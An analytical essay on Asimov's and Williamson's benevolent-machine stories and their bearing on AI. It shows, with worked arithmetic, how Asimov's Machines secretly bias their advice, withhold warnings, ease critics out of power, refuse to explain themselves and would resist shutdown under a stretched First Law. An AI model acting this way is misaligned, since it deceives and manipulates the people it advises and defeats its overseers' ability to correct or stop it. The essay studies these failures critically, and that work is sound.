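# Fictional benevolent machines that steer humanity by subtle means

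## What are these stories, and what rules bind their machines?

Science fiction has many guardian machines, which are far more capable than people and have the task of protecting them from harm. In a small group of these stories, beginning in the 1940s, the machine ends up in charge of human affairs even though it keeps its rules, and nobody in the story can point to a moment when it disobeyed. It has not broken down, has no wish to conquer anyone, and injures almost nobody, at least as its rules define injury. Isaac Asimov and Jack Williamson wrote the best-known versions.

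"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is the last story in Asimov's collection *I, Robot*, published the same year. In 2052, four giant computers called the Machines, one for each region of the planet, plan the world economy. Small errors have begun to appear: World Steel has made twenty thousand tons too much, and a canal in Mexico is two months late. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that a group hostile to the Machines is ignoring their instructions to discredit them. Susan Calvin, a psychologist of robots, thinks the Machines are causing the errors themselves to ease their opponents out of positions of influence. In her account they use subtle means, without force, threats or open orders. Calvin admits she is guessing, and the Machines never confirm it. The story ends with Byerley calling the idea horrible and Calvin replying that it may be wonderful.

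Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is much grimmer. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town, finds that a new shop has opened to supply humanoids, small black robots all run by one central brain on the distant planet Wing IV. They cook, build and drive better than any person can, and the trial is free. They also take away whatever might hurt the people they serve, including kitchen knives, footballs and novels about unhappy characters. They may perform brain surgery on people who keep hating the arrangement. The humanoids consider the operation a kindness, so a reader who finds it monstrous disagrees with them about what "harm" means. Williamson followed the story with a novel, *The Humanoids* (1949), which first ran as a magazine serial in 1948. Kirkus Reviews found the novel more hopeful than the original story.

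Asimov explored similar ideas in other works. In "Evidence" (1946), Calvin argues that a robot would make the best possible head of government because its rules would make it incapable of tyranny. She adds that it would step down after a decent term, because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had ruled them. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov's robots arrive at a Zeroth Law, which outranks all their other rules and forbids a robot to harm humanity or allow it to come to harm.

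### One magazine, after Hiroshima

"With Folded Hands" and "The Evitable Conflict" first appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction*, an American monthly that John W. Campbell had edited since 1937. *Doorway Into Time* (Moskowitz, 1966), an anthology that reprints Williamson's story, reports that Campbell fed writers ideas, demanded elaborate rewrites and bought nearly 200,000 words a month for two magazines. He cared more about how ordinary people would live with a new technology than about how it worked. Asimov attributed the robots' rules to a conversation with Campbell in December 1940, but Campbell held that Asimov already had them in mind and only needed to write them down. Asimov dedicated *I, Robot* to Campbell, "who godfathered the robots".

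Asimov was also reacting against stories in which a robot destroys its maker. He complained about the endless supply of them in a passage that Roger Clarke quotes in an essay on the robot stories. Asimov's own robots were to be "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". Engineers build in safeguards, so his robots would have them, and the stories would come from what those safeguards did in odd circumstances.

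Williamson then made the safeguards the problem. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, reads "With Folded Hands" as a reply to Asimov in the pages of the same magazine. On this reading, Williamson kept Asimov's benevolent robot, rather than returning to the murderous one, and looked at it from a different angle. The dates fit, but Williamson was answering Asimov's early robots, the helpful servants and miners, because "The Evitable Conflict" came three years later. Stoddard was writing for the Libertarian Futurist Society, which gave Williamson's story a prize in 2018 as a classic of pro-freedom fiction, so the emphasis on liberty is unsurprising, but the two sets of robots are clearly similar even without it.

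The atomic bomb is part of the background to both stories. Asimov said that it "made science fiction respectable", a remark quoted in a March 2026 Deseret News article on "The Evitable Conflict". In a 1946 preface quoted by Moskowitz, Campbell wrote that a modern writer goes beyond predicting atomic weapons and cares most about what they will do to politics, economics and culture. The July 1947 issue, whose first story was "With Folded Hands", also carried an editor's article, "Too Perfect Plastic", praising Teflon, which had withstood the corrosive uranium compounds of the Manhattan Project.

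In each story, people accept a guardian because their own wars have frightened them. Byerley recalls a twentieth century of ideological wars that atomic weapons had made unsurvivable, until robots and space travel made the quarrel seem less important. Sledge, who invented the humanoids, had discovered a force that could split heavy atoms at a distance, and within about a year a war fought with it had ruined Wing IV. He made the humanoids out of guilt, as machines "able to save men from themselves". The two authors drew different morals from the same fear. Googe (2017) notes in a university thesis that Asimov kept defending technology after the war as something that could help humanity and even prevent conflict. Sledge had believed much the same, but he spends the story trying to undo the result.

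### The rules as written

Asimov first set out the Three Laws of Robotics together in "Runaround" (1942). Two engineers are stranded on Mercury with a robot that will not come back, and one of them ticks the rules off on his fingers:

- **First Law:** "a robot may not injure a human being", nor may it let someone come to harm by failing to act.
- **Second Law:** "a robot must obey the orders given it by human beings", unless carrying out an order would break the First Law.
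- **Third Law:** "a robot must protect its own existence", though only for "as long as such protection does not conflict with the First or Second Laws".

The ranking of the laws matters, but it is not absolute. Each law creates a push of a certain strength in the robot's brain, and the robot follows the sum. The robot in "Runaround" is an expensive model, so its makers have strengthened the Third Law. The engineers casually order it to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool, and the casual order creates only a weak push. The robot advances until the danger outweighs the order, then retreats, and ends up circling at the distance where the two pushes balance, babbling Gilbert and Sullivan. One of the engineers breaks the deadlock by walking out into lethal sunlight, which triggers the First Law and overrides the other two.

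Williamson's rule is far shorter: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." In the 1947 *Astounding Science Fiction* story, it appears on the shop sign and on every humanoid's chest. The humanoids call it the Prime Directive, a name *Star Trek* later used for a nearly opposite rule against meddling with other civilizations. The magazine's line under the title gives away the plot: "To serve and obey mankind was good; to protect—was to destroy!"

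Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay comparing the two authors, argues that the Prime Directive makes the same basic points as the Three Laws but leaves out self-preservation. The Directive's wording does omit it, but Sledge designed the central brain to defend itself and the Directive against anyone who might tamper with them, so the humanoids protect themselves about as firmly as any of Asimov's robots.

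### Four kinds of rule

Both codes contain several different rules, although each code looks like a single commitment to human safety. The plots depend mostly on the differences between these rules.

| Kind of rule | In the Three Laws | In the Prime Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on doing harm | First Law, first half | Absent from the wording; a humanoid states it separately |
| Duty to prevent harm | First Law, second half | "Guard Men from Harm" |
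| Duty to obey | Second Law, below the First | "Serve and Obey", with no stated rank |
| Non-interference clause | None | None, apart from a private exemption for the inventor |

A ban on doing harm covers only the machine's own acts, so a machine that does nothing satisfies it. In both stories the ban has an exception. A humanoid tells Underhill that its kind cannot injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another". Calvin similarly says that the Machines may do a person minimal harm if that saves a greater number.

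The duty to prevent harm requires much more of a machine, which has to look for dangers and forecast them. There is always another danger somewhere, so this work never ends. The machine also needs a great deal of judgment. In an interview with Deseret News, the bioethicist Wendell Wallach gives the example of a robot that sees someone with a knife bent over a fallen soldier. The robot cannot tell whether to step in until it knows if the person is an enemy or a medic.

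In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), Asimov separated the First Law's ban on harming people from its duty to protect them. People in the story work amid low doses of radiation that are safe for them over short periods but destroy robots. Robots keep rushing in to rescue them and are wrecked, so the manufacturer builds some with only the ban. Calvin is appalled because such a robot could drop a heavy weight toward a man without breaking the rule, knowing it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then decide not to catch it. Asimov's engineers normally want the duty as well because the ban alone is easy to get around. The duty also gives a guardian machine a reason to manage people's lives.

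The duty to obey gives people only limited control over the machines. Under the Three Laws, a robot must obey an order to go away only if it foresees no harm to people. The Prime Directive does not rank its parts, and though "obey" comes earlier in the sentence, the humanoids act as if guarding people matters more. When Underhill demands door knobs so he can reach the bathroom without calling for help, the humanoid pleasantly explains that human beings no longer need to open doors.

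Underhill wants a non-interference clause there, a rule that a guardian machine must leave human choices alone outside its protective task. Neither code has one. Obedience is a poor substitute, because it protects a choice only if somebody gives an order, and only until the machine sees a risk in that choice. A non-interference clause would protect some choices even without an order. To add much, it would also have to override the duty to prevent harm at least some of the time.

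In Williamson's story, Sledge wrote a private exemption into the humanoids that forbids them to enter his home, touch him or limit his freedom of action unless he asks. The exemption covers only him and ranks below the Prime Directive. It is harder to say whether a clause protecting everyone's freedom would have worked better, and the answer depends heavily on whether that clause also ranked below the Prime Directive.

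### Why the stories bear on AI

Some proposals for advanced AI resemble these plots. To limit what a superintelligence, a system that outthinks people at nearly everything, might do with its advantage, people could give it only the job of preventing catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague. They would otherwise run their own lives and would rarely notice the guardian. In the terms above, this limited guardian machine has a duty to prevent only the very largest harms, along with a non-interference clause. The limit might not hold, because preventing a catastrophe means acting on its causes, which can include who controls a factory, who wins an election and what people think of the guardian. In "The Evitable Conflict" the great danger, as Calvin sees it, is that people will destroy the Machines and wreck the economy. The people who might do this are company directors and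 engineers who resent taking a computer's advice. Even a guardian limited to preventing catastrophes could find a reason to interfere with them.

### A story as a thought experiment

A thought experiment is an imagined case used to test an idea. The person assumes certain conditions, works out what would follow, and reconsiders the idea in light of the result. A short story can do the same at greater length if the author holds the conditions steady. Deseret News describes Asimov as using fiction as a laboratory for technologies that did not yet exist.

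These stories set useful conditions by ruling out the ordinary explanations for a machine going wrong. Byerley spends most of "The Evitable Conflict" eliminating them. The Machines correct their own faults. Nobody can feed them false data, because they reject any figure that clashes with everything else they know, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. Nobody can check their reasoning directly either, because each Machine is the product of ten rounds of design in which one artificial brain helped to calculate the next. Williamson also rules out greed and malfunction. The humanoids want nothing for themselves, and Sledge's whole complaint is that they work perfectly. That leaves the rule itself as the main suspected cause, and real accidents seldom isolate a cause so clearly. But the author also decides what happens, so a story can expose a gap in a rule without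 showing how likely a real machine would be to fail in that way.

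## How do Asimov's Machines steer an economy they cannot command?

In "The Evitable Conflict", Stephen Byerley lists several small economic failures. There is a surplus of steel, a canal is late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain have fallen short since the spring, and a food plant at Tientsin in China is laying men off. Byerley admits that none of this matters much in itself. The extra steel would cover a few days of world demand at most, and the engineers from Tientsin can work in Java or Ceylon.

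Byerley worries because the Machines should not make mistakes. People stopped fighting over who should own the factories once every owner would run them the same way, on the Machines' advice. If people lose faith in that advice, he expects the old struggle for power to return and thinks it could end in a final war.

The best sign that something has changed is the level of waste in the Eastern Region, which Byerley raises with its administrator, Ching Hso-lin. Waste is still below a tenth of one percent of turnover, but it was nearer a thousandth of one percent in the Machine's first years, so it may have grown almost a hundredfold. Ching attributes this to complexity. The East feeds 1.7 billion people largely on yeast, its yeast industry is twenty times its old size, and each of two thousand strains needs its own diet. His explanation is reasonable, but so are those the other three regional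 administrators give for their own troubles.

### Byerley's three suspects

Byerley first suspects the Machines. Vincent Silver, the research director at Susan Calvin's old company, tells him that they correct their own faults and that no human could check their reasoning. So Byerley and Silver, in strict secrecy, give one Machine the original data on steel, its own answer and the surplus that followed, and ask it to explain the difference. It replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." Silver suggests that the Machine may have lacked data, which he thinks unlikely, or that the First Law may prevent it from admitting that its answer could harm anyone.

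False data would shift the blame to people, but Hiram Mackenzie, who administers the Northern Region, rules it out. The Machine rejects any figure that does not fit, so a saboteur would have to invent a set of false figures consistent with one another and with years of earlier data. Mackenzie thinks this is beyond human ability, or nearly so. He does mention knowledge that never reaches the Machine, such as a cotton buyer's feel for a tuft of cotton, but Byerley does not pursue the point.

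The remaining possibility is that someone is ignoring the Machines' advice on purpose to discredit them. The Machines only advise and, as Byerley points out, cannot make anyone obey. Executives follow the advice because it has usually been good.

Byerley goes through the Regions looking for a motive. The East and the Tropics are too busy growing, and Europe is too weak. The North is still the strongest Region but is losing its lead. It is also home to the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful men who resent being "the Machine's office-boy". Its members include five directors of World Steel; at least one man at Consolidated Cinnabar, which mined Almaden; Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal; and Rama Vrasayana, who ran an iodine plant in the East.

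Calvin remarks that these men have all done badly. Byerley thinks this is natural, because anyone who ignores the best advice gets worse results. Calvin thinks the Machines arranged it. Members of the Society would do worse than their colleagues under either explanation, so the membership list is not enough to decide between them. A record of what each Machine advised and what each man then did would be far more useful, but Asimov supplies almost none of it.

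### How the Society's members lost their posts

Vrasayana's case shows most clearly how a Machine could ruin someone without giving an order. One of the Machine's main jobs is to decide where factories should go, and it is supposed to keep harmful competitors out of the same area. It nevertheless allowed a second iodine plant, with a more efficient extraction method, in Vrasayana's city, and Vrasayana went into receivership. Ching is surprised that the Machine never warned Vrasayana to modernize or merge, though not that it permitted the new plant, because the new method was spreading everywhere. Vrasayana now works as an engineer in the rival plant, with less pay and responsibility.

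In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) modeled a machine that considers how likely a person is to follow its advice and can choose to say nothing. They wanted it to speak only when advice would matter most. Calvin's Machine would weigh silence in much the same way, but for a purpose of its own, and the man who needed the warning would suffer as a result.

Part of the canal works caved in. Lincoln Ngoma, the Tropic Region's administrator, remembers no deaths. When officials ran Villafranca's data through the Machine again, its answers differed from the ones he had used, which apparently ignored the effect of heavy rain on the cut. Villafranca protested that the Machine had given a different answer the first time and that he had followed it faithfully. His superiors offered him a lower position, and he quit. Ngoma tells this from memory while looking for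 a file he cannot find, and he assumes Villafranca was making excuses.

If the engineer Villafranca was telling the truth, the Machine gave him a bad answer, which he followed, and later a good one, so that the record made him look careless. This would be more aggressive than withholding a warning. Calvin does not say whether she believes him. She only lists the loss of his post among the things the Machine brought about.

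The mercury mines at Almaden are changing owners more indirectly. Madame Szegeczowska, who administers Europe, suspects without evidence that the directors of Consolidated Cinnabar never consulted the Machine, though they say they did. Recent economic troubles have made people in the Spanish province restless, and the company is selling the mines to a local group, which she expects to follow the Machine more reliably. In Calvin's account, the Machine has replaced the people in charge of Almaden without ordering anyone to sell.

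World Steel is the case with the least evidence. No character reports that a director has lost a job, and Calvin says only that the directors are losing their grip on the industry "or will".

| Case | What the characters accept | What rests on somebody's word |
|---|---|---|
| Iodine plant | A better rival opened, no warning came, and Vrasayana lost his business | Calvin: the Machine intended this |
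| Mexican Canal | A cave-in happened, the second calculation differed, and Villafranca quit | Villafranca: the first answer was different and he followed it |
| Almaden | Output fell and the owners are selling | The directors: they consulted the Machine |
| World Steel | The company made too much steel, and five directors belong to the Society | Calvin: the directors are losing control |
| Request for an explanation | The Machine's exact reply | Silver and Calvin: what it meant |

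Calvin bases her reading of the reply on the word "admits". Silver took the reply to mean that the Machine had no explanation it could give. Calvin thinks it had one and would not admit it, because people would suffer if they knew. She is also the source for the whole story, which she tells a reporter five years later. By then, she says, she had found out "all the truth", but she mentions no new evidence.

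### The arithmetic of adjusted advice

Byerley assumes that a Machine loses control when an executive ignores it, but Calvin answers that the Machine uses his disobedience as data for the next problem. It learns how far each executive tends to stray and in which direction. It then gives him adjusted advice, biased just enough that his expected disobedience leads to the right result.

Suppose the Machine wants a mill to make 100 tons of steel, and the executive in charge habitually adds 10 tons to whatever it recommends. The Machine advises 90. He adds his 10 and makes 100, believing that he has overruled it. In general:

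- advice = target − expected deviation
- output = advice + actual deviation = target + (actual deviation − expected deviation)

A habit that the Machine predicts doesn't affect the result. A bolder executive who always adds 40 tons also makes 100, because the Machine advises him to make 60. Output misses the target only by the part of the deviation that the Machine failed to predict. The table shows the results when the Machine expects the executive to add 10 tons and so advises 90.

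| What the executive does | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 10, as usual | 100 | 0 |
| Adds 12 | 102 | +2 |
| Follows the advice exactly | 90 | −10 |
| Cuts 10 | 80 | −20 |

Sudden obedience causes a larger error here than slightly stronger disobedience, which suggests another reading of Villafranca's case. If he had a history of second-guessing the Machine, its first answer might already have corrected for this, and following it exactly would have produced a bad result. Asimov never raises the possibility, but it would explain how an engineer could obey a Machine that makes no mistakes and still end up with a cave-in.

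Most people settle somewhere between the advice they receive and their own opinion, rather than adding a fixed amount to the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) works out the best advice for a listener who takes a weighted average of the two. If an executive privately favors 120 tons and gives the Machine's figure equal weight, the Machine must advise 80 to get him to 100. If he gives its figure only a quarter of the weight, it must advise 40. The less he trusts the Machine, the more it has to distort its advice, and if he ignores the advice, no figure will work.

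Liu and Sinchaisri also considered an adviser that is penalized for moving away from some reference figure, which could be the honest one. The penalty reduces the distortion but does not eliminate it. For the executive who weighs the two figures equally, a moderate penalty might raise the advice from 80 to 90, and he would then settle on 105.

Calvin cannot explain the surplus steel with this arithmetic alone. If World Steel's directors habitually make too much and the Machine allows for it, production matches demand and Byerley has nothing to complain about. The correction would also help the Machine's opponents. If the Machine called for 90 and the directors made 100, customers would buy all 100, and the directors could argue that they plan better than it does.

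To weaken them, the Machine has to aim for the wrong amount on purpose. If customers want 100 tons, it can choose a target of 105 and advise 95. The directors add their usual 10, end up with 5 tons that nobody wants, and have a file showing that the Machine told them to make less. Calvin is therefore claiming both that the Machines can reach a target despite disobedience and that they have chosen targets that hurt the Society slightly. The second claim depends on how the Machines interpret the First Law. The formula is the same for honest and dishonest targets, and Liu and Sinchaisri say that their adviser's target may be the truth or some objective of its own.

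### Ordinary uses of the same idea

Ordinary algorithms can also account for disobedience. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, tested this in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, where workers receive algorithmic instructions on which box to use for each order. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing. The researchers trained a model to predict when a worker would switch to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages beforehand. In a randomized trial, the adjustments reduced the rate of switching for targeted packages from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time by 4.5%.

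The improvement was modest, and workers still overrode the new instructions for almost a quarter of the packages that the model had singled out. Alibaba designed its new algorithm to reduce overriding, whereas the Machines' adjusted advice, as Calvin describes it, depends on the executive overriding it.

An adviser can have good reasons to recommend something other than the ideal plan. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) gives the example of a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing. A doctor who accepts the treatment and then falls back on old habits may do worse than one who never tried it. In one version of the example, the ideal plan does worse than no advice unless the person follows it at least 95% of the time. For someone who follows advice less than 90% of the time, the best recommendation is to carry on as before.

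A well-meaning adviser in this position can still recommend something other than what it thinks is best. Calvin's Machines go further because they adjust their advice secretly and, if she is right, use the adjustments against some of the people they advise.

### An executive who catches on

Adjusted advice works best on a listener who takes it at face value. In their model, Liu and Sinchaisri assume that the listener does not try to work out the adviser's intentions. They also ran an experiment in which 69 people played a city manager making forecasts, such as how many applications a grant program would receive. In some rounds, players saw figures from two supposed AI advisers. Without telling the players, the researchers set one figure to be wrong by exactly as much as the other, in the opposite direction, so that averaging the two would give the right answer.

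Average error was 24.9 with the offset advice and 30.3 without it, but the difference was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The researchers set the offset by assuming that players would weigh the two advisers equally and ignore their own first guess. Where they measured the weights, players gave their own guess about a third of the weight. Unlike real advisers, the researchers also knew the right answers when they designed the advice.

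Suppose the steel executive finds out that the Machine subtracts 10 tons to offset the 10 he usually adds. He hears 90, works out that it wants 100, adds his usual 10 and makes 110. The Machine now expects him to add 20, so it advises 80. He works this out too and makes 110 again. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, discuss the same problem for public forecasts. A forecaster who allows for people's reactions finds that they react to the revised forecast as well, and so on without end.

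Grunberg and Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster can sometimes escape this regress. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out their argument. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) what happens once people have reacted to it. If R is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast cause no jumps in the outcome, and the outcomes stay within fixed limits, then some forecast satisfies P = R(P) and comes true. Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election polls in the same year.

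The result is more useful to a forecaster, who only needs a number that comes true, than to the Machines, which need a number that leads to their target. Such a number may not exist. If the executive will make 110 tons whatever he hears, the Machine can predict his output perfectly, but no advice will get him to make 100.

Even an accurate forecast requires a great deal of knowledge. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know how the whole market responds, including how much people will believe the forecast, and may never find this out. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Calvin's account works only if Asimov's Machines have very detailed knowledge of people.

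The Machines therefore have a practical reason to keep quiet about the surplus steel, because executives who understood the method could stop it from working on them. Calvin's kinder explanation is that people would be unhappy and their pride would suffer if they knew how much the Machines were managing, and this could also be true. A vague suspicion would not help an executive much. If he knows that the Machine shades its figures but not by how much or in which direction, 90 could stand for 100 or for 80. Byerley is roughly in this position after Calvin tells him her theory.

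### Acting at random

An executive could instead try to be unpredictable by tossing a coin each month to choose between adding 5 tons and adding 15. The Machine still advises 90, because he adds 10 on average, and it misses its target by 5 tons every time, an error it cannot remove. But the executive gains little, since the coin toss determines whether the total is too high or too low.

Random behavior matters even less to a planner of a whole economy. If a hundred executives toss their own coins, most of their errors cancel out, and the total typically misses a target of 10,000 tons by about 50. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet found that an adviser can also plan for irregular disobedience when decisions come in sequence. In their model, the best recommendation is the same whether people depart from it independently at random or at the most damaging moments, as long as the adviser knows how often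 they comply and what they do otherwise.

An occasional second opinion is harder for the adviser to handle. Liu and Sinchaisri imagine a person who can also ask a personal AI assistant, whose answer the adviser can predict. If the person always or never asks it, the adviser can allow for this and lose nothing. If the person asks only sometimes, the adviser has to give one recommendation for both situations, and it cannot suit both when the assistant disagrees with the adviser's target.

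In the steel example, suppose the second source is 30 tons away from the Machine's target and carries as much weight as the executive's own judgment and the Machine's advice combined. The Machine's best advice then leaves a typical error of 10 tons if the executive asks the second source two times in three, the worst frequency for the Machine. Asimov's executives would have trouble finding such a source, because each Region has a single Machine and, as Calvin points out, each Machine relies on the results of the other three.

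### The right to say no

Every executive in the story is free to reject the Machine's advice, but this freedom gives him control only if a different choice would change the result in a way he intended. The executive who habitually adds 10 tons lacks that control because the Machine allows for his habit, advising 90 tons so that he makes 100. If he were more obedient, it would advise 100 and he would still make 100.

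On any particular day he can act out of character and change the output. To do this usefully, he needs to know the Machine's real target for the mill, and adjusted advice hides it. His right to refuse is less useful to him because he may think he is rejecting a plan for 90 tons when 90 tons was never the target.

Adjusted advice can also cancel out knowledge that the executive has and the Machine lacks. Sun and colleagues found that warehouse workers sometimes departed from the algorithm because they had better information. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet explain that the algorithm ignored whether items could fold or squash, so workers could fit some orders into smaller boxes. Suppose the steel executive adds 10 tons every month because he knows of a customer missing from the Machine's data. A Machine that treats this as stubbornness will subtract 10 tons from its advice, leaving that customer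 without steel.

The executive could make 110 tons whatever the Machine advised, but it could still advise nine other mills to make a little over a ton less each. That would bring total production back to the intended level, so he would control his own mill but not the supply of steel. Vrasayana was even worse off. He could have rejected every recommendation the Machine gave him and still gone bankrupt, because the decision that ruined him was about somebody else's factory.

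Many people would not use the right to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. In one experiment, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already felt favorably toward AI. Byerley's administrators have had years of good advice and have little reason to check it. Ngoma says of the Machine, "We do what it says," though in the same speech he calls it a mere labor-saving device that his Region could do without.

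### Why Calvin expects Byerley's plan to fail

Byerley wants to outlaw the Society, remove its members from every responsible post, and make all future applicants for executive and technical jobs swear they do not belong to it. He accepts that this means giving up some civil liberties but expects Congress to agree. Calvin predicts that he will be "hampered at every turn" and that the plan will be impossible to carry out.

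She thinks he has misunderstood the problem, because the Society's members are failing in their attempts to disobey the Machines. She also believes the Machines could deal with him as they are dealing with the Society, through their "absolute control of our economy". She does not explain how, but the methods she has already described would be enough. The government would need to replace many managers at once while keeping their factories running, and it would depend on the Machines' advice throughout. The Machines could fail to warn it about an unsuitable replacement, or let shortages appear wherever the purge went furthest. They would also use Byerley's own decisions as data, like any other executive's.

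Calvin does not say why the Machines would want to stop Byerley, whose plan would remove the people who threaten them, but her other remarks suggest an answer. In her account, the Machines do individuals only minimal harm, so Vrasayana lost his business but kept a job in the same industry. Byerley would remove every member of the Society from responsible work, including some who have caused no trouble. He would also take many experienced people out of industry at once, and Calvin believes that the Machines regard economic disruption as the greatest harm to humanity. The Machines already have a slower and gentler way of dealing with the Society.

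Byerley never tests Calvin's prediction, because the story ends with their conversation. She says no one can stop the Machines, but their power has a weak point that Byerley identified earlier that evening. They can work around one stubborn executive only because nearly everyone else still takes their advice. If enough people ignored that advice, the Machines would have no other mills to adjust and no rival factories to encourage. A small society of factory heads endangers them mainly because it might persuade others to ignore the advice too.

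## How does a rule against harm become permission to rule?

The Machines could steer even people who disobey them by adjusting their advice. Susan Calvin thinks the First Law, which forbids robots to harm anyone, also requires the Machines to ruin Rama Vrasayana's iodine business and to keep information from Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government. She takes Byerley through the reasoning in a few minutes, mostly by asking him questions, and he agrees with the early steps before he sees the conclusion.

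### Calvin's argument, step by step

Here is the argument in order, including the steps Calvin passes over quickly, with a verdict on each.

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. This is the First Law, which Calvin takes as given.
2. A robot that foresees harm to someone must therefore act to prevent it. This is valid, since it only restates the second half of the Law.
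3. The Machines work for everyone, so for them "a human being" becomes "humanity". This is valid as an extra duty, but invalid as a replacement for the duty to each person.
4. Economic disruption harms humanity more than anything else does. This is a factual claim, and Byerley accepts it without argument.
5. The destruction of the Machines is the likeliest cause of future disruption. This is also a factual claim, which Byerley supplies himself, unwillingly.
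6. The Machines must therefore protect themselves. This is valid only while people cannot manage without them.
7. They must ease anyone who threatens them out of power, doing as little harm as possible. This is invalid without a further rule for trading one person's harm against another's.
8. People would be unhappy to learn all this, and unhappiness is harm, so the Machines must hide it. This is valid only if the secret does less harm than the truth.

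### The duty to step in

The second half of the First Law already makes ordinary robots hard to work with. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", robots rush to rescue staff who are working in weak radiation. When the staff tell them that half an hour of exposure is safe, the robots answer that a man might forget and stay for an hour. They go in even under strict orders to keep out.

Later in the story, Calvin has a weight dropped toward a seated man ten times, and a force beam knocks it aside each time. Sixty-two normal robots spring forward at every drop. Her colleague Peter Bogert says that by the third or fourth drop they must have known the man was safe.

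These robots override people's judgment about the risks they take because of a remote possibility of harm, though none of the robots wants to run anything. The Machines have the same duty and can see much further ahead, including how almost any economic decision could eventually harm somebody.

### From a human being to humanity

In *The Complete Robot* (1982), Asimov placed a later story, "Feminine Intuition", directly after "The Evitable Conflict". Calvin reads the First Law quite differently in the later story. Her colleagues cannot find a witness to a robot's last words because they have questioned only scientists. She realizes that the witness was a truck driver. She tells them that the Law covers "any human being" and that a robot makes no distinction between people.

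A law that protects each person also protects humanity, at least in the sense that nobody can injure humanity without injuring some people. Adding a duty to protect humanity is therefore harmless as long as the original duty stays in force, but Calvin's Machines seem to replace it. Calvin speculates that they may be leading people toward a farming civilization with a smaller population, or toward a society of rigid castes, if that would be best overall. The original wording would make a Machine responsible for what it did to each person in the lowest caste, while the new wording would let it accept their misery for the sake of humanity as a whole.

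The change of wording matters less in Vrasayana's case, because a Machine that still thought about individuals could also have ruined him if it was allowed to add up harms. Asimov's robots do this. In "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), research director Keith Harriman describes a robot that must harm either a talented young artist or five elderly people. It harms the artist, because one is less than five. Harriman explains that the engineers chose to "go by numbers" because a robot that stopped to judge talent or usefulness might take too long to act.

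Going by numbers gives a planner of the whole economy enormous latitude. Earth has 3.3 billion people in "The Evitable Conflict". Suppose that an economic collapse would hurt each of them as much as losing his business hurt Vrasayana, and that removing ten men from their posts would certainly prevent it. The removal is then justified whenever

probability of collapse × 3.3 billion > 10

or, in other words, whenever the chance of collapse is above about 1 in 330 million. Almost any critic of the Machines with a little influence would pose that much risk. A real collapse would also hurt many people far more than it hurt Vrasayana, which lowers the threshold further.

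The First Law itself contains no permission to weigh one harm against another in this way. In "Evidence" (1946), Calvin's colleague Alfred Lanning insists that a robot may not harm any human, "variety skunk, or variety angel". Calvin asks him about a madman about to set fire to a house with people inside. She says a robot would kill the madman if that were the only way to stop him, breaking the rule in order to keep it "in a higher sense". She adds that the conflict might drive the robot mad.

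SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics* describes the Machines as technically violating the First Law, though only for "very small values of 'harm'". That seems right, and the harm being so small may explain why the Machines show no sign of strain, unlike the robot in Calvin's example.

### What is left of obedience

Self-preservation comes last in the Three Laws, so an ordinary robot will destroy itself if ordered to. A Machine that accepted Calvin's argument would refuse, because shutting down would disrupt the economy and harm people, and the First Law outranks any order. The Third Law still ranks last, but the First Law now gives the Machine a second, stronger reason to preserve itself.

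The same reasoning covers any order that might weaken the Machines. It covers Byerley's request for an explanation of the surplus steel, and would also cover an instruction to give Vrasayana his factory back. People could still command the Machines in matters that the Machines considered harmless. They would lose control only when they and the Machines disagreed about what was dangerous, which is when they would most want it.

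Calvin's case for self-preservation also has a gap, because she and Byerley discuss only the Machines' destruction. Destroying them overnight would probably cause chaos, but retiring them over thirty years, while people learned to plan an economy again, might not. Her argument therefore gives the Machines a reason to resist sabotage but no reason to stay forever.

### Hurt feelings as harm

Asimov had worked out the case for secrecy nine years earlier in "Liar!" (1941). An accident in the factory produces Herbie, a robot that can read minds. Unlike most robots, Herbie can tell when a remark has hurt someone, so it treats disappointment and injured pride as harms and tells people whatever they want to hear. It falsely tells Bogert, who wants Lanning's job, that Lanning has resigned, and falsely tells Calvin that the man she loves is in love with her.

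The lies are soon exposed when Bogert confronts Lanning. Calvin, humiliated, takes revenge. Lanning and Bogert want to know what went wrong in Herbie's assembly, but learning the answer from a machine would hurt their pride, so Herbie will hurt them whether it answers or stays silent. Calvin repeats both halves of this dilemma until Herbie screams and collapses, permanently insane.

The Machines follow the same rule as Herbie without breaking down, because they can choose the smaller of two harms and he cannot. They also seem to rely more on withholding information than on lying, although they may have lied to Villafranca, the canal engineer. Adding up the harm to everyone also favors secrecy, because if people learned that the Machines were in control, even a slight humiliation for each of 3.3 billion people would add up to a great deal.

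Calvin leaves out the drawbacks of secrecy. People who do not know that the Machines are managing them cannot object if the Machines have misjudged their interests. They also cannot check the two factual claims, about disruption and its causes, that the argument depends on.

She doesn't act as though the truth were very dangerous, either. She tells the story to a reporter whose news service could reach three billion people, and nothing in the book suggests the Machines try to stop her. If she is right about people's pride, her story will cause most of the harm the secret was supposed to prevent.

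### The official who may be a robot

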